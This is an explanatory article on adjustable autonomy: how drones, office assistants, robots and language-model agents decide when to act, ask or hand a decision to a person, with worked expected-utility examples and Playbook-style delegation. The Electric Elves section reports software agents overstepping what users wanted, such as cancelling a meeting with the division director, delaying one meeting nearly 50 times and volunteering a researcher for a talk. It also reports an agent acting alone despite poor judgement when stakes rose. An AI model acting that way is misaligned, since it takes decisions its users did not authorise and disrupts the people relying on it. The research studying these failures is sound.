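# Adjustable autonomy and policy-governed delegation between people and machines

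## What does it mean for a machine's independence to be adjustable?

A system has adjustable autonomy if its degree of independence can change while it runs. The idea comes from engineering and human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and it applies to aircraft, spacecraft, robots and software. For example, a company might send a survey drone to photograph a flooded valley. The drone flies its planned route, corrects for wind and takes pictures on its own. If its camera detects people on the ground and the route would bring it close to them, it hovers and sends a request to its human operator, who approves, refuses or redraws the route. The operator can also take over at any moment and fly the drone with a hand controller.

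The hardware is the same in all three situations, but how much the drone is allowed to do before a person has to act varies. The rule about people on the ground is a policy, an explicit rule outside the flight software that permits, forbids or requires actions under stated conditions. The policy author and the operator are often different people. For example, a safety manager may have written the rule months earlier. Engineers call it a transfer of control when the drone passes a decision to the operator or the operator gives the flying back to the drone.

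Automation is the older and broader word. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. Autonomy suggests something closer to self-government, and its meaning is more disputed. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a study for the US Department of Defense, uses a modest working definition, in which autonomy is a capability that lets a particular action be automatic or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing. Under this definition, any capability that people delegate to the machine counts as autonomous, and the machine's designers set the boundaries.

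*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates two senses of autonomy: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. If a drone can fly safely around people but must still ask permission first, its ability is wasted, a problem the paper calls under-reliance. If a drone with poor obstacle sensing flies unsupervised, the problem is the opposite, over-trust. Changing a setting in mid-flight alters only the drone's self-directedness, not its competence, so the adjustment helps only if whoever makes it has a fair idea of what the drone can do.

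In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it as it carries out the detailed control, and occasionally redirects it or takes over. Delegation means giving a task to another agent, with some freedom over how to do it, while keeping the authority to direct or recall it. The drone's operator delegates the survey and then supervises the flight. The operator and the software share control when the operator steers the camera while the software flies, and they trade control when the operator takes over the whole aircraft.

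### Who makes the change

Engineers sort adjustable systems by who changes the level of autonomy. In adaptable automation, the person changes it, as when the operator picks up the controller. In adaptive automation, the system changes it in response to workload, performance or events. For example, a drone might stop sending routine requests because its operator is already dealing with three alarms. In a mixed-initiative arrangement, either side can start the change. The survey drone is mixed-initiative because it starts a transfer when it detects people, and the operator can start one at any time.

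Some researchers use "adjustable autonomy" more broadly than others. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, allow a human user, another system or the autonomous system itself to make the adjustment. Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003), in *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, describe it as the strategies a software agent uses to choose whether it, a human user or another agent should make a decision at a key moment. The broader 1998 definition leaves open who should choose the decision-maker, which is one of the main things people disagree about.

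### Scales of independence

If independence can go up and down, it is natural to want a scale for it. The best-known one came out of undersea work. In the 1970s human divers were reaching their depth limits and nobody could build a fully autonomous robot to replace them, so engineers looked at adding modest computer help to remotely controlled vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways of dividing a decision between operator and computer. Four of them give the flavour:

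- Level 1: the person makes every decision and takes every action, with no help from the computer.
- Level 5: the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
- Level 10: the computer decides and acts by itself and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when a distracted operator doesn't respond. A drone at level 5 hovers and waits, while a drone at level 6 goes ahead. From level 7 to level 9 the computer always acts without permission, and the levels differ only in what it tells the person afterwards. The survey drone operates at about level 7 on its ordinary route, where it acts and then reports, at level 5 near people, and at level 1 or a little above when the operator flies it by hand.

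The scale mostly concerns choosing and acting. A machine also collects and interprets information, and it can be very independent in one of these jobs and not at all in another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. They meant the model as a design procedure. A designer proposes a level for each function and first asks how it would affect people's workload, grasp of the situation, tendency to stop checking, and skills over time. The designer then weighs the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The effects on people come first because, they argue, automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

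Here is roughly how the drone comes out on the four functions:

| Function | On the route | Near people | Flown by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | High: cameras and positioning run unaided | High | High |
| Analysing it | High: software builds the map and detects people | High | High: people still show up on the operator's screen |
| Deciding | High: software picks speed, height and next leg | Low: software proposes, operator decides | None |
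| Acting | High: software flies | High, once the operator approves | Low: software only steadies the aircraft |

Only one row changes between the first two columns, because the operator has taken back one kind of decision and left everything else alone. The drone still drops from 7 to 5 on the ten-level scale, which can be mistaken for a general loss of independence.

Dorais and colleagues list four things that a system's "level" of autonomy can refer to: the complexity of the commands it executes, how many of its subsystems run autonomously, when it will override manual control, and how long it can operate by itself. In their rover examples, finding evidence of layering in a rock takes more autonomy than driving straight for ten metres, and running for a year takes more than running for a day. A system can easily rank high on one measure and low on another. If one rover follows only simple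 driving commands but runs unattended for a year, and another can find layered rock but needs a person back within the hour, it is hard to say which is more autonomous.

### The case against levels

By 2012 this kind of difficulty had led a Defense Science Board task force to recommend giving up on levels of autonomy altogether. The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and concluded that they did little to help design and did some harm. It objected that the levels were inaccurate, because a mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and each can have its own division of work between human and computer. A vehicle may therefore be at more than one level at the same moment, as the survey drone is when it waits for permission to approach someone while its camera keeps operating without help. The board also objected that the military services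 had turned a descriptive vocabulary into a development roadmap, with each level as a milestone above the last. It said developers then built the computer functions that a given level called for instead of looking for the best combination of human and machine, and that the resulting designs were brittle and needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

The claim about accuracy is hard to dispute, but the claim about consequences rests on the judgement of people who had seen the programmes up close. A comparison of designs made with and without levels would be stronger evidence. The board does report that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft, but it attributes that figure to demand exceeding what the system was designed for, so the figure is little evidence about the effect of levels.

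The board proposed replacing levels with three questions about a design. Designers would ask which functions the machine takes over for each kind of user, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and how that division shifts between the start, middle and end of a mission. They would also ask what the whole system gives up in exchange, for instance whether software tuned for expected conditions performs worse in unexpected ones. The board expected humans and computers to exchange initiative and roles as events unfold, which is adjustable autonomy, though the board didn't call it that. It objected to measuring autonomy by levels and wanted more adjustment than a fixed level allows.

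Bradshaw and colleagues built on the board's argument. They point out that levels are not consistently ordered, because it is often unclear whether one action ranks above another, and a machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness. They also object that levels encourage people to think of work as a sequence when much of it happens at the same time, and that a level gives a software engineer very little guidance on what to build.

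People who build, buy or regulate machines still need some way to compare them. A critique on the website Technology and Society of the car industry's levels, which run from no automation to a car that drives itself everywhere, accepts that new technologies need terms that let people describe them, compare them and keep track of their risks. It objects that the levels point towards full automation without addressing whether that is desirable. The Defense Science Board also accepts that the original levels were a tool for describing what was going on in a system at a given time. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

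It is less clear whether refined versions do better. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on how researchers study people and automation. David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened the issue with an article on the assumptions behind types and levels of automation. Responding to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions then fail to match what researchers observe. This counts against using the four-function model to predict performance, but it can still be a decent way to record who does what.

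The critics seem right to reject a single number for a whole machine, but they are less persuasive when they object to a level for one function at one moment. A machine that approaches people unless vetoed is more independent than one that asks before approaching them. Adjusting independence requires some ordering of this kind. The board uses one too, describing autonomy as a continuum that starts from complete human control of every decision. Levels are still used despite the criticism, and researchers now propose them for AI agents, which are systems built on language models that act through software tools.

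### Origins of the term, and the dispute over teammates

The idea behind adjustable autonomy predates the term. From the 1940s, human factors researchers studied which functions suit people and which suit machines, a discipline they called function allocation. The best division varied with time and circumstance, and Bradshaw and colleagues trace both adaptive allocation and adjustable autonomy to the hope of shifting responsibilities as conditions changed.

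The term "adjustable autonomy" took hold in the late 1990s among people working on software agents and space robotics. In 1999 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a symposium called "Agents with Adjustable Autonomy". In a paper for the symposium, *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, Schreckenghost (1999) linked the interest in it to shrinking operations staffs and more capable automation in the control of space systems. Dorais and colleagues cite a schedule for a crewed Mars base that gave each crew member about one hour a day to monitor, maintain and repair every system on the base. At the time, a space shuttle flight had dozens of people on monitoring alone, around the clock. In a 90-day ground test with only a small subset of the base's systems and constant outside support, a crew of four spent roughly an hour and a half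 each day on maintenance and repair. The base would therefore have to run itself most of the time. But nobody could predict everything a crew would meet on Mars, and Dorais and colleagues argued that a control system that can call on a human for help is simpler to design than one that must handle any situation alone.

The Mars work also bears on a dispute between people who see such a machine as a tool, which its user directs and answers for, and people who want to design it as a teammate that coordinates its work with theirs. Adjustable autonomy seems to offer a middle way. In the design that Dorais and colleagues describe, the crew can take control of any system at whatever level of detail they like, as they would with a tool. But the system also treats people as intelligent agents to inform and learn from, requests help, and can stop an operator from accidentally draining a rover's batteries.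 Dorais and colleagues do not claim that this settles the dispute, and Bradshaw and colleagues doubt that moving tasks back and forth is enough for teamwork. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that each transfer creates new ways in which person and machine depend on each other, and that a machine that cannot show what it is doing, or why, makes a poor partner however finely people can adjust its freedom. They also insist that only people bear responsibility for the outcome and decide how much authority a machine gets.

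## When should a machine act, ask or hand over the decision?

The survey drone asks its operator about people on the ground because a rule requires it to. But no policy author can write a rule for every decision, and a machine that asks about everything saves people no work. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate when a machine should act by itself, ask, or leave the decision to someone else. Most use decision theory. For each option, they multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the option's expected utility. The machine then takes the option with the highest expected utility.

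### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this idea to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which sets out twelve principles. Several of them cover when and how the software should act. It should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, ask when the answer is worth the interruption, and let the user start or stop it easily. When it is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly.

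Horvitz tested the principles in LookOut, an assistant for the Microsoft Outlook email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to check the calendar or schedule something. A text classifier is a program that learns to sort messages from labelled examples. Its first training set had about 500 messages relevant to scheduling and 500 that were not. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. If it couldn't identify a specific day, it showed the whole week.

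Some invented numbers show where the boundaries between the three options come from. Suppose a draft appointment is worth 10 if the user wants it and −20 if the user doesn't. A question is worth 8 if the user wants the appointment, slightly less than acting because the user has to answer, and −1 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utilities are:

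- Act: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- Ask: 8*p* − (1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 1
- Do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when 9*p* − 1 is above zero, so when *p* is above 1/9, or about 0.11. Acting is better than asking when 30*p* − 20 is greater than 9*p* − 1, so when *p* is above 19/21, or about 0.90. Between these two thresholds the software should ask. At even odds, asking is worth 3.5 and acting is worth −5. If the software could not ask, it should switch from doing nothing to acting when *p* reaches 2/3.

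The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and the penalty for an unwanted question is 4 instead of 1, the threshold for asking rises to about 0.33 and the threshold for acting falls slightly, to 0.89. The software then asks less often, mostly because it does nothing in more cases. Horvitz similarly argues that the penalty for an unwanted action is larger when the user is absorbed in another task, so the threshold for acting should be higher. If the user is in a hurry, the penalty for failing to help is larger and the threshold for acting falls. LookOut's users could enter these values themselves or set the two thresholds directly.

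Horvitz also studied when to offer help. Data from several users showed that people spent longer on longer messages before turning to the calendar, though the effect levelled off for very long ones. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

If the user ignored a question from LookOut, a calendar assistant, LookOut waited a while, apologised and disappeared. This works because the user can always click on its icon later, but it works much less well when other people are waiting for the decision.

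### The Electric Elves

A research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran into this problem in its Electric Elves project, which gave the group's members software assistants. About ten people used them heavily between June and December 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday, which tracked their location, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and put them forward to give talks. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user was generally the better judge, but might not see Friday's question, leaving everyone else waiting in the meeting room.

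Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how the first version failed. Friday learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to leave the decision to its user, both from the user's earlier answers. After handing over a decision, it waited indefinitely, and so did the user's colleagues. The team then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. The results were better, but there were still some dramatic errors:

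- One Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

Both versions committed too early. If a machine hands over a decision for good and the person doesn't reply, everyone is left waiting. A fixed time limit solves that problem by returning the decision to the machine, but the machine gave it up because its own judgement was poor, and that judgement is no better after five minutes without a reply. The 50 short delays came from a different fault. Friday chose each delay without looking ahead to the next one.

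Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for changing the arrangements with other people to gain time. H(5)A means asking the person, waiting up to five minutes and then acting. For a meeting, HDHA means asking the person, postponing the meeting to give them more time to answer, and acting only if they still don't reply. Postponing disrupts everyone's schedule, but it can do less harm than keeping people waiting or making a bad guess.

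### How long to wait for an answer

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues need to know four things: how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is by any given time, how much harm delay does, and the benefits and drawbacks of gaining more time. A small invented example shows how the first three combine.

Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 and the machine's is worth 6. The person's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is about one in ten, however long the machine has waited. Delay lowers the value of the decision by 0.02 times the square of the minutes elapsed, which is 0.5 after five minutes, 2 after ten and 8 after twenty.

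Acting at once yields 6. Waiting indefinitely always gets the better decision, but the average squared waiting time is 200, so delay costs 0.02 × 200 = 4 on average and the result is again 6. If the machine instead waits until time *T* and then takes over, the expected utility is:

EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ 0.1e^(−0.1*t*) (10 − 0.02*t*²) d*t* + e^(−0.1*T*) (6 − 0.02*T*²)

The integral covers the cases in which the person replies in time, and the last term covers those in which the machine has to decide. With *T* at 10 minutes, the probability that the person replies in time is 63%. These replies contribute 6.32, less 0.32 for the delay, or 6.00. In the other 37% of cases, the machine's decision is worth 6, less 2 for the delay, which adds 1.47. The total is about 7.47, clearly better than either simple approach.

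Ten minutes is also the best time to take over. At any point, waiting one more minute gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of gaining 4, the difference between the two decisions, so the expected gain is about 0.4. The loss from delay grows by 0.04*T* per minute, a rate that reaches 0.4 at ten minutes.

This depends on each minute of delay doing more harm than the last. If the harm were a steady 0.3 per minute, the machine should wait as long as it takes for a reply, and if it were a steady 0.5, the machine should act at once. Scerri and colleagues show more generally that if the harm from delay doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should never take it back. Handing over a decision for good is therefore sometimes the right strategy, even though it failed badly for the Elves.

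Postponing a decision helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. It gains very little if the person is about to answer anyway, and it does some harm and no good if the person is unlikely to answer. Scerri and colleagues show that no fixed number of postponements is best in every situation. They also generated random teams with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70% of these teams the best strategy included more than one transfer of control.

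### Choosing a strategy as things change

In a real office, response times vary with the device and the decision. Users took about five minutes to answer a question on their workstation, about an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. Friday therefore had to reevaluate its strategy whenever its user moved.

Scerri and colleagues handled this with a Markov decision process, a standard way of planning under uncertainty. The designer lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and the rewards and penalties. An algorithm then works out the best action for every situation, taking into account what may happen later. For one meeting, Friday's process had about 2,800 situations, each combining factors such as the time left before the meeting, the user's location and whether the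 user had replied. Friday could ask, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce whether its user would attend. It received a reward if the meeting took place, and a larger one if the user was there. It received penalties for keeping colleagues waiting, for rescheduling and for interrupting the user, with a larger penalty for a message to a phone than for a box on a screen. The designers set an infinite penalty for delaying the same meeting a fourth time.

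When the researchers varied these penalties, Friday's behaviour changed in a way they hadn't seen reported before. When the penalty for rescheduling was low, Friday rescheduled without asking because mistakes hardly mattered. As the penalty rose, it asked more often at first and then less often, because at very high penalties not rescheduling was clearly the safe choice. Raising the penalty for wasting colleagues' time had a similar effect, but the reason was more worrying. When that penalty was very high, Friday acted alone despite its poor judgement, because waiting for an answer that might not come would have caused too much delay. Higher stakes can therefore lead a machine to act alone more often, even if it is no more competent.

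Some users wanted to overrule these calculations, so the team let them forbid or require particular actions. For example, some told Friday never to move a meeting to lunchtime. A user who was sure to answer when in the office could require Friday to ask whenever they were there. The algorithm then looked for the best strategy within these limits.

The new version ran around the clock, and over seven months its agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own. Friday agents also held auctions to choose speakers for the group's research meetings, and the software picked the speaker in five of seven cases. People stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. The four kinds of error listed above did not recur, and the remaining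 mistakes were typically asking a few minutes too early. Conditions varied so little between auctions that the researchers could replace the decision process with three lines of code that wait for a human choice and then decide. This code closed the auctions at nearly the same times.

This is good evidence that planning ahead fixed the faults of the first version, but it doesn't show how well the method would work elsewhere. The users belonged to the group that built the system, and the designers already knew which errors the new version had to avoid. Scerri and colleagues didn't compare the office with a similar one that had no agents, and they acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one.

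Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. People also felt they had less privacy because their location was on a web page. The project was set up to study coordination among software agents. Looking back in *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) count adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms among its main lessons, and describe all three as problems they had not anticipated.

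### Learning how much independence to use

Friday's designers had to supply most of its costs and probabilities in advance. Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and their colleagues wanted a machine to learn from experience where it needs help. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), they describe a planner that chooses both an action and a level of autonomy for it. Their main example has four levels:

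- No autonomy: a person carries out the action.
- Verified autonomy: the machine proposes the action and needs approval first.
- Supervised autonomy: the machine acts while a person watches and can override it.
- Unsupervised autonomy: the machine acts with nobody involved.

Each level requires some human effort. The machine also has a profile of the levels people currently allow for each action in each situation. At the verified level it records approvals and refusals, and at the supervised level it records whether the person overrides it. It uses these records to learn to predict how the person will respond, and it plans how to reach its goal with the least total effort, including human help. If it predicts that a new level would take less effort, it must get permission before trying it, a safeguard that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

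They tested the idea on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and go through doors on a campus. The robot could see a door's colour but didn't know what it meant, and the meaning varied from building to building. At first it needed either approval or manual help at every obstacle. In a test with a single repeated delivery, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first run. By run 150 it had stopped asking, and it carried out 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to a person. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to reach nearly the best level of autonomy in every situation on its route. With random deliveries across the campus it needed about 375, and by run 450 it was close to the best level almost everywhere.

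In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that learned which doors to leave to people, though it did not necessarily get better at opening doors. They define competence as the best level of autonomy for a situation, given the human help available, so a robot without arms can be competent at deliveries if it knows to ask someone to load its basket. They also think it is useful for a machine to respect limits without understanding the reasons for them, because a person may know about black ice that the robot's sensors can't detect.

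Their driving example shows that asking isn't always possible. A car stuck behind an obstacle has to edge into the oncoming lane to get past. Before it pulls out, it can stop and ask for approval. Once it is in the oncoming lane, it can't safely stop to wait for an answer, so it has to continue under supervision or give up control. The best time to ask can therefore be well before the difficult moment.

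Basich and colleagues prove that the system eventually settles on the best level of autonomy, provided that the person responds consistently and the pattern of responses eventually stops changing. The system must also keep encountering every situation, and people must be willing to allow the levels along the way. The outcome also depends on how the machine represents the world. If a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and can't tell the two kinds apart, sensible approvals and refusals will look random to it. It will then settle on a low level of autonomy, which is safe but leaves some of its ability unused. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), includes a method that treats this apparent inconsistency as a sign that the machine should distinguish more finely between situations. The dissertation also extends the approach to several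 operators who differ from one another and whose condition varies.

### Agents that share one person's attention

For AI agents, the usual difficulty is a gap in the instructions. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of research on uncertainty in language models, distinguishes three ways an agent can respond to its own uncertainty. It can decline to act, try to find out why it is uncertain, or ask questions that will reduce its uncertainty later. The reason for the uncertainty affects which kind of help is useful. A clarifying question can settle an ambiguous request, but an agent that can't do the task even with clear instructions should hand it over.

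The simplest method is to tell the agent to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to seek clarification before acting if the goal is ambiguous or lacks key details. The model must judge what counts as ambiguous, and the instruction leaves out the downside of interrupting the user. Other researchers have gone back to explicit calculations much like Horvitz's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues that weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. It also cites Gulati and colleagues' finding that the value of a clarification depends on what is missing and how far the agent has got with the task.

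Wang and colleagues study one person who oversees several agents. In their example, a developer runs two copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One is building a daily sales report and needs to be told which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and needs to be told whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped, and the developer can answer only one question at a time.

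In their mathematical model, an agent can search existing records for the answer, ask a question, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point asking becomes the better choice. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and a single search finds it 60% of the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance.

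The model gives two results that a calculation for one agent and one question would miss. An agent with other work can benefit from asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. And the best question for the person to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so it can't be found just by having each agent compute a priority score and picking the highest. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the time and effort it required was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18–31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. In tests with language-model agents doing purchasing tasks, the method required the least time and effort on average in every setting. The agents completed every task correctly, so the method saved time and effort but did not improve the answers.

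### The numbers the machine has to guess

All these methods need an estimate of how well the machine would do on its own and of how soon, if ever, the person would respond. The earlier example of waiting for a reply shows what happens when the estimates are wrong:

| Machine's assumption | Reality | When it takes over | Expected result | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean reply time is 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 7.47 | 7.47 |
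| Mean reply time is 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 4.82 | 6.06 |
| Its own decision is worth 9 | 2 | 2.5 minutes | 3.66 | 6.54 |

If the person has gone out and takes an hour on average to reply, the careful ten-minute strategy does worse than acting immediately, which yields 6. Waiting indefinitely would yield −134, so the machine's ability to take the decision back still prevents most of the damage. An overconfident machine takes over before the person has had a fair chance to answer. Overconfidence also makes LookOut's thresholds select the wrong option. If the software estimates a 0.95 probability that users want an action when they want it only 70% of the time, it will act and gain 1 on average, whereas asking would have gained 5.3.

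Small errors in setting the costs in a machine's decision process may not matter much. Scerri and colleagues varied these costs for Friday and found that its choices hardly changed near the values they had used. In other ranges, a small change in a cost altered Friday's behaviour sharply, so small errors might matter more in another application.

Availability is the easier of the two to estimate, because a system can record how long people take to reply. But it also depends on how much the machines ask. Scerri and colleagues note that a user who is handed many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them, and they left that problem for later work. Wang and colleagues deal with the queue, but they assume that the person is equally likely to be available in every period, however many questions have come in. They also assume that the agents know or can estimate the chance that a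 search will succeed, and that the person's answers are always correct. Friday's designers also assumed that its users' answers were always correct.

Competence is harder because some mistakes leave no record. Human feedback doesn't fully solve this because, as Basich and colleagues acknowledge, their system is only as competent as the person in charge believes it to be. If that person underrates the robot, it will ask for help it doesn't need. Judging from the design, overrating it looks more dangerous to me, since a person who approves everything would teach the robot that it needs no supervision. In the four-level version, the robot gets no feedback when it operates unsupervised, so it would have no way within the model to learn that it had been given too much autonomy.

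Basich and colleagues suggest starting with strict limits where failure would be serious, such as around pedestrians, and looser ones on a quiet motorway. Many of today's products rely on fixed permission prompts instead of estimates. Experiments that compare changes of autonomy level made by machines with those made by people test whether the machine's estimates are good enough to use. Making actions easy to undo also helps. In the LookOut example, if the user could reverse an unwanted appointment so easily that the penalty for it fell from 20 to 3, the threshold for acting would fall from 0.90 to 0.50, and a badly judged probability would do much less harm. A drone's collision with a person can't be undone, which is a good reason for a safety manager to write the rule about people in advance.

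## How can a person delegate a task without scripting every step?

A drone's operator could enter every waypoint by hand, which is slow and leaves the software little to do. A single "survey" button would be quicker, but the operator couldn't use it to point out a road that matters or a field to avoid. People who manage other people rarely have to choose between these extremes, because they can give a colleague just a goal, or explain the awkward parts in detail and leave the rest to them.

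Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, proposed giving operators the same flexibility with machines. They argued that this flexibility could improve operators' grasp of the situation, balance their workload and help them use automation more accurately. It requires a delegation interface that lets operators assign goals, plans and constraints in as much or as little detail as they choose.

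The best-known example is Playbook, which Christopher Miller and colleagues developed for unmanned military vehicles. The name comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play and the players work out its details. In the software, a play is a named, reusable plan template that an operator can call and adjust.

### What the operator and the software share

A coach can be brief because the players already know what the play involves. Playbook allows the same brevity through a shared hierarchical task model, a tree in which each task breaks down into smaller ones. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of a play called "Overfly". Its steps are to get a drone airborne, fly to the target, photograph it and leave. Flying to the target breaks down into flights between waypoints. The tree can also hold alternatives, such as launching a new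 drone or using one already in the air. An operator can command the whole play, one of its steps or a single waypoint.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each of which puts a different duty on the software. The examples here are for a drone searching a road:

| What the operator gives | Example | What the software must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goal | Find out whether the road is passable | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
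| A full or partial plan | Fly along the road from west to east | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Something to avoid | Stay clear of the hospital's helicopter pad | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | Photograph the bridge within 50 minutes | Do it, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | Sharp pictures matter more than speed | Choose the option that scores best |

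The difference between a goal and a plan matters when things go wrong. If fog covers the road, software with a plan keeps flying along it even if its pictures are useless, while software with a goal can look for another way to find out whether the road is passable.

Priorities are useful when an operator can't predict what will come up. Miller calls them a policy, though they rank outcomes, whereas the safety manager's rule about people on the ground forbids an action. He built a separate system in which commanders set priorities for a battlefield communications network. For example, a commander could give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but raise it to 0.8 for a particular reconnaissance task. The software checked each request against the commander's priority statements, usually from the most specific to the most general, and used the first match to decide who got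 network capacity.

In Playbook, a planner turns incomplete instructions into a full plan or reports that no plan would work. Miller describes a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. After choosing an attack on an airfield as the play, the user had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. They could then press a "Finish Plan" button, or first specify the formation, the route or the aircraft. A workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections.

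### A road search from start to finish

Suppose a flood has damaged a 48-kilometre road and an operator at its western end has two drones. Each flies at 60 kilometres an hour, or 30 while searching, and can cover 90 kilometres on one charge. This invented example uses the kinds of instruction that Miller describes.

The operator calls a play named "Search road", marks both ends of the road on a map and assigns the two drones. The template already contains the take-off, search and landing. The operator then restricts the play by requiring both drones to stay clear of the hospital's helicopter pad and one of them to photograph the bridge at kilometre 40 within 50 minutes.

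When the operator asks for a complete plan, the planner reports that there isn't one. A drone that flies to the far end and back covers 96 kilometres, which is 6 more than its range. The operator adds a sports field at the eastern end as a landing site, and the planner finds a solution:

- The first drone searches the first 32 kilometres and flies home.
- The second flies over that stretch at full speed, searches the last 16 kilometres and lands at the sports field.

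The second drone reaches the bridge after 48 minutes, and both drones finish searching after 64. The operator checks the route and timings, then launches the play.

Twenty minutes later, the first drone is at kilometre 10 and its camera shows a stranded car. The operator tells it to circle there for 15 minutes. If nothing else changed, the search would now take 79 minutes, so the planner divides the remaining road again. The fastest plan, in which the second drone starts searching at kilometre 27, would take 69 minutes, but that drone would reach the bridge three minutes late. The planner therefore starts the second drone's search at kilometre 30, which meets the deadline and takes 75 minutes. The operator can save six minutes by dropping the deadline.

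Miller's combat-aircraft prototype planned missions only before take-off. Changing a play in flight is harder because the software has to account for the parts already done. For instance, if a drone is in a holding pattern when the operator calls a play, the plan shouldn't include a take-off.

### Settling in advance who decides what

The road search example doesn't specify how much the planner may do without approval, such as whether it could have moved the second drone's starting point. Miller's 2005 paper treats this as a separate choice from the size of the task. An assistant told "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has a bigger task than one told which website to book through, but either might need approval before paying.

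Miller sets out six degrees of authority, which mostly match steps on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At the lowest degree, the person plans and acts, and the machine only comments. An operator can set the degree separately for each step of a play, so takeoff might need approval while the flight to the target doesn't. The operator can also set it separately for each piece of equipment. In one of Miller's examples, the software can use a company's own drone freely but must ask before using one that belongs to the whole battalion. This answers part of the Defense Science Board's objection to levels, since no single number has to describe the whole machine.

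Choosing a degree of authority for every step would be tedious during a mission. A working agreement between people and automation can instead settle in advance who does what and when the machine must ask. Miller's scheme comes close to this by setting default authorities for kinds of task and equipment. For the road search, an agreement might let the planner decide how to divide the road, require it to report any change of more than five minutes, and reserve every landing outside the home base for the operator, who then only has to think about exceptions.

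Some defaults depend on what is physically possible. If a person can't inspect individual flight-control commands in time, the machine must either have full authority over them or report afterwards. Miller also warns that a right to override may be of little use, because the person may step in too late or destabilise the system by doing so.

### Competence, workload and unpredictability

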